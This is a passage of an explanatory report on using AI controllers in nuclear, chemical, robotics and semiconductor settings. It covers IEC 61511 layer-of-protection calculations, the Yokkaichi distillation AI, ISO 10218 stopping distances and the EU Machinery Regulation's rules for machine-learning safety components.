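The experiment tested things a simulation leaves out, including real neutron detectors with their noise, a motor that takes time to move, and a connection across several states. It also showed one way to try a learning system on a working reactor without connecting it to the reactor's own controls. These results are useful to anyone who plans to operate a reactor remotely.

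A power-producing microreactor would be a much harder test:

| | PUR-1 | A microreactor with 10 megawatts of heat |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the reactor's own heat on the chain reaction | Slight | Strong, and it changes with power |
| Decay heat an hour after shutdown | At most about 100 watts | About 100 kilowatts |
| What the AI could move | One weak auxiliary rod | Possibly the main rods or drums |
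| Changes in demand | None | Customers' use of heat and electricity |
| If the AI shuts the reactor down | An experiment stops | A town or base may lose power |

An AI trained on PUR-1 would have had little training on a core whose reactivity falls as it warms, so it might not control the larger reactor as well. Holding the power steady is also the easiest task. The tests that Idaho National Laboratory (2026) proposed in March included a harder one, in which the system would detect an unexpected change in reactivity and return the reactor to normal, but the July announcement does not mention such a test.

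AI controllers should have a separate test for faulty signals. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* describes an AI that adds a correction to a nuclear plant's ordinary control loop during difficult power changes. The combination performed less well when a signal stuck, although the ordinary loop kept the system stable. PUR-1 would be a good place to repeat the stuck-signal test on real equipment, because a stuck signal there could do little harm.

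The length of the run also matters. By the 3/p rule, even eight hours of control without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that failures occur no more than about once every 2.7 hours on average.

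## Process plants and factories

Chemical plants have gone further than nuclear ones in letting AI run equipment. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI has adjusted two valves on a distillation column for more than four years. The owner could allow this partly because the plant had safety equipment that did not depend on the person or AI controlling the valves. IEC 61511, a functional safety standard based on the more general IEC 61508, sets the rules for this independence in the process industries.

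### The controller and the safety instrumented system

IEC 61511 divides a plant's automation into the basic process control system, which keeps temperatures, levels and flows where the operators want them, and a protection system called the safety instrumented system. Each of the protection system's tasks, such as shutting off steam at a set pressure, has a safety integrity level (SIL). Control Global's *The evolution of plant automation* explains that the process control system may not carry out any such task rated SIL 1 or above.

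An AI that chooses setpoints or valve positions is part of the process control system, and the standard limits how reliable the owner can claim it is. The owner may not assume that an ordinary controller causes dangerous upsets less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). If an ordinary control function also serves as a layer of protection, the owner may not claim that it fails less than one time in 10. To claim higher reliability, the owner would have to build the controller to the standard for safety systems, which is very hard to do with a neural network. A better AI can therefore save energy and improve the product, but beyond these limits it doesn't reduce the protection the plant needs.

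The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, reports that designs that integrate the control and safety systems are increasingly common, and that a few plants run both on the same logic solver, the computer that decides when to trip. Suppliers then keep the functions apart with, for example, separate inputs and outputs or different processors. An owner who adds AI to a shared design has more to check, such as whether engineers install new model versions with the same software tool that edits trip settings. If they do, an engineer updating the model could change the trip settings by mistake.

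### Multiplying the layers

Engineers use layers of protection analysis to decide how much protection a process needs. They estimate how often something starts a dangerous sequence of events, then multiply by the chance that each layer fails to stop it. If the resulting frequency is too high, they add another layer, as Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* describes.

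Take an AI that controls the heating of a vessel full of toxic liquid and causes one dangerous upset in 10 years. An alarm then tells an operator to cut the heat, and this layer fails one time in 10. The safety instrumented system fails one time in 1,000. The expected frequency of a release is:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per year

That is one release every 100,000 years. If the AI caused ten times as many upsets, there would be one every 10,000 years, even with the alarm and the trip working as well as before.

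As in the assurance case for the steam controller, a shared sensor would undermine this calculation. Suppose half of the trip's failures come from its temperature sensor, which sticks at a low reading once in 1,000 years and stays stuck until the yearly test. If the alarm uses the same sensor, the operator gets no warning when the stuck sensor disables the trip. If the AI uses it too, the stuck sensor also causes the upset.

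| Arrangement | Dangerous upsets | Chance that both layers fail | One release in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensors | 1 in 10 years | 0.0001 | 100,000 years |
| Separate sensors, ten times as many upsets | 1 a year | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Alarm and trip share a sensor | 1 in 10 years | 0.00055 | 18,000 years |
| Alarm and trip share a sensor, ten times as many upsets | 1 a year | 0.00055 | 1,800 years |
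| AI, alarm and trip share a sensor | 1 in 10 years, plus one whenever the sensor sticks | Certain if the sensor sticks | 1,000 years |

In the last case, the sensor determines the accident rate almost by itself, and a better AI would hardly change it.

The rate at which the AI causes upsets is hard to prove. By the 3/p rule, an owner needs 30 years without an upset to show, with 95% confidence, that the AI causes no more than one in 10 years. Four years without an upset support only a claim of no more than one in 16 months. With separate sensors, that rate gives one release in about 13,000 years. An owner who needs one in 100,000 years has to add more protection, such as a second trip that measures pressure instead of temperature.

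The calculation can also favour the AI. If operators who adjust the heat by hand cause an upset every two years, an AI that causes one every 10 years makes a release one-fifth as likely.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The column at Yokkaichi separates butadiene from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when it became part of ENEOS Materials. Rain or snow could cool the column suddenly, and conventional automatic control could not handle such changes. According to Control Global, ENEOS's Yoshiro Sakura told a Yokogawa conference that the company chose this column because operators still had to intervene often, and that it did not want to replace controls that already worked well.

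The project started in August 2020 with a government subsidy for industrial safety. Yokogawa (2022) reports that, before closed-loop use, engineers compared the AI's choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. They then ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers couldn't explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they trained the AI further.

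In the 35-day trial in early 2022, the operators mainly monitored the AI, and the team had planned how to respond if it malfunctioned. All of the column's product met its specification. Over the following year, according to Yokogawa (2023), the AI kept the process stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS then formally adopted it. Plant staff told Yokogawa that the model works within 5% of the target level and that they hope to reduce this to about 2%.

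Yokogawa reports a 40% cut in steam use, but according to a footnote, this covers only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level. If that was a quarter of the column's steam, the total saving would be 10%. The companies don't explain in the announcement how they allowed for differences in weather or production. In the chiller trials, engineers allowed for such differences by switching between the AI and the old controls every day.

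It is also unclear how long any one version has run, which an owner would need to know to use the four-year record as evidence. The 2023 announcement says the same model remained in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but Yokogawa's later account says a new version started after the shutdown in spring 2022. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns.

Sakura said the AI had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. None of the published accounts gives the numerical limits on the AI's actions, how often it reached them, how often alarms or interlocks acted, or how often operators switched it off after the trial. "Without problems" could mean that the safety equipment never had to act, or that it acted and worked. Anyone planning a similar system needs to know which, because a layer calculation starts from the number of times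 the AI pushed the column towards a trip.

Staff would like to use the AI next in polymerisation, which turns butadiene into rubber, but they expect this to be difficult. It may also be more dangerous than distillation. Polymerisation releases heat, and a warmer mixture reacts faster, so a small error can grow by itself. Distillation depends on heat from outside, so cutting off the steam usually settles the column. Polymerisation would need its own layer calculation even if the AI controlled it as well as it controls distillation.

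Other plants use AI in similar ways. In 2025, Yokogawa announced that several AI agents based on the same method were controlling the removal of acid gases at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Imubit, an American company, sells neural networks that send setpoints to controllers in oil refineries. Most public evidence about such systems comes from their suppliers, who tend to publish savings but not the number of trips.

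### Stopping a robot in time

In factories, the hazard is often a moving robot arm. The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. The current edition of Part 2 was published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few.

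The simplest safeguard is a protective stop, which halts the robot automatically when, for example, someone opens a gate or steps into a scanner's field of view. An emergency stop is different because a person has to press it. For work without a fence, IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, lists three methods in the standard:

- **Hand-guided control:** a worker moves the arm directly.
- **Speed and separation monitoring:** the robot slows down or stops before a person gets too close.
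- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch a person, but not hard enough to injure them.

Speed and separation monitoring depends on stopping distance. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, a usual assumption in machine safety, and the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes steadily for 0.4 seconds. The person covers 0.8 metres in that half second. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and 0.2 metres while braking. With a margin of 0.2 metres for measurement errors and a reaching hand, the minimum separation is:

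0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres

A real installation may need a larger margin, since an outstretched arm is longer than that. If the robot slows to 0.25 metres per second and brakes just as hard, the minimum distance falls to about 0.56 metres. If the detector takes 0.5 seconds to react instead of 0.1, the minimum at full speed rises to about 2.3 metres. A neural network that recognises people accurately but slowly could therefore make the robot harder to work with.

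An AI planner can choose the robot arm's path without being part of the safety function. The safety function measures the arm's speed and its distance from the person, and stops the robot if the person is too close, whatever path the planner chose. Engineers judge a robot safety function by its rate of dangerous failures per hour. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the 2025 edition no longer requires a particular fault-tolerant design if this rate is low enough. Engineers can calculate the rate for a scanner and a braking circuit. They have no accepted way to calculate it for a learned planner, but they don't need to if the planner is kept outside the safety function.

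The planner still affects safety indirectly. If it keeps steering the arm towards people, the arm will stop constantly, and workers may be tempted to disable the scanner. The planner could also change the arm's job. IDEC, which makes industrial controls, explains that a robot application includes the workpieces and the task program, and that an integrator can approve only a complete application as collaborative. An arm that can safely brush against a worker while holding a foam block can't do so while holding a knife. If the AI can choose among tools or tasks, the integrator has to assess each permitted choice and block the rest.

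A new path can also turn a harmless contact into a harmful one. IBF Solutions distinguishes contact that pushes a person, who can move away, from contact that clamps part of the body. A planner trained mainly to save time might route the arm close to a table, where it could trap a hand. The integrator can prevent this by setting a zone around the table that the safety controller, not the planner, enforces.

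### Learning under the EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, new machines in the EU will have to meet *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It singles out safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers can assess many kinds of machine themselves, but these components need an outside assessor, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* notes. Machine-learning safety systems built into a machine also need one, but the assessor examines only that system.

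A robot with a conventional scanner would not need an outside assessor just because its planner is learned. The manufacturer would need one if a neural network detected people and triggered the stop.

The Regulation also covers the control systems of self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and must let people correct it at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. For a person detector that makes 20 decisions a second, at 100 bytes each, a year of data comes to about 63 gigabytes, excluding images. No control system may change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard.

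The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". In ordinary English, the term fits an adaptive system better than a frozen model. An article by the certification company Intertek, on the website of Cristal Standards (2025), argues that it covers both, because a frozen model's behaviour also came from learning. Intertek sells assessments, so it may benefit from this broader reading. But even if the term covers only adaptive systems, that might not help a manufacturer much. Devices that detect people are also on the Regulation's second list, and a manufacturer can assess those itself only if it follows official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Standards for learned detectors are still missing, so a frozen detector would probably still need an outside assessor.

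The EU has changed the Machinery Regulation three times, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. A correction in 2023 moved the starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027, where it remains, and an amendment in 2024 added procedures for emergencies. The third change, in July 2026, matters most for AI. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the EU has standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

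Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises this change for leaving workers' protection uncertain for two years, and points out that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. Requirements for outside assessment, movement limits and decision records apply from January 2027, but detailed duties on matters such as training data, human oversight and reporting of serious incidents will come later. The AI Act's duties for AI in products would not have started until August 2028 either, so workers lose out only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules.

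Manufacturers also have little official guidance on the new terms. The Commission published four chapters of its guide to the Regulation in autumn 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions by October, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding, but it may settle how assessors treat frozen models.

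### A ruined wafer and a toxic release

Factories can let AI learn in service where a mistake costs only money. Chipmakers have used a simple form of such learning for decades, called run-to-run control. A machine deposits a thin film on a batch of silicon wafers, a gauge measures the film, and software adjusts the settings for the next batch:

new estimate = λ × measured rate + (1 − λ) × old estimate

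Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the software updates its estimate of the deposition rate. Suppose the film should be 100 nanometres thick and the machine normally deposits 2 nanometres per second, so each batch takes 50 seconds. As the machine gets dirty, the rate falls to 1.9 and the film comes out at 95 nanometres. With λ = 0.4, the new estimate is 1.96, so the next batch runs for 51 seconds and its film is about 97 nanometres thick. The film in the batch after that is about 98 nanometres thick. A larger λ would correct the error faster but would also react more to random errors in the gauge.

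A neural network can do the same job with hundreds of settings, and it will sometimes get them wrong. If a batch is worth $100,000 and the AI ruins one a month, the mistakes cost $1.2 million a year, which the owner would accept if better settings earned $3 million. The gauge catches each bad batch before the next step, so the loss stays small. Thousands of measurements a year also show whether the AI is improving.

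Even here, learning needs an independent check. If the gauge reads 5% high, the software will make every film about 5% too thin, and every measurement will look perfect. An electrical test might not reveal the error until two weeks later. At 10 batches a day, the factory could have ruined 140 by then, worth $14 million. Measuring one batch in 10 with a second gauge would limit the loss to about $1 million.

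The same factory may use arsine, a gas that can kill in small concentrations. The economic argument for learning from mistakes does not work for an arsine leak:

| | Film too thin | Arsine leak |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Lost money | Possible deaths |
| Time to catch the mistake | Until the next production step | Seconds to minutes |
| Way back | Scrap the batch or redo the film | None for anyone already poisoned |
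| Data for learning | Thousands of batches a year | Almost none, and each case is an accident |
| Learning in service | Reasonable within fixed limits | Unsuitable for the leak protection |

An AI can learn to adjust how long a film takes to deposit, and perhaps the gas flow within a narrow range, while gas detectors and a conventional shut-off valve guard against leaks. The AI should have no access to the detectors' alarm levels, the valve or the exhaust fans. The Machinery Regulation also requires machines to contain or capture hazardous substances where the manufacturer can't eliminate the hazard, so the enclosure has to work whatever the AI does.

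EU law draws a similar line between quality and safety. In its July 2026 amendment, the European Union explains that AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety does not perform a safety function. However, a product defect can become a hazard after the product leaves the factory. A speck of metal in a battery cell may cause a fire months later, and a weak weld can cause a pressure vessel to burst. If an AI learns to weld such vessels faster, every vessel it welds needs a fixed inspection afterwards, with pass marks the AI can't change.
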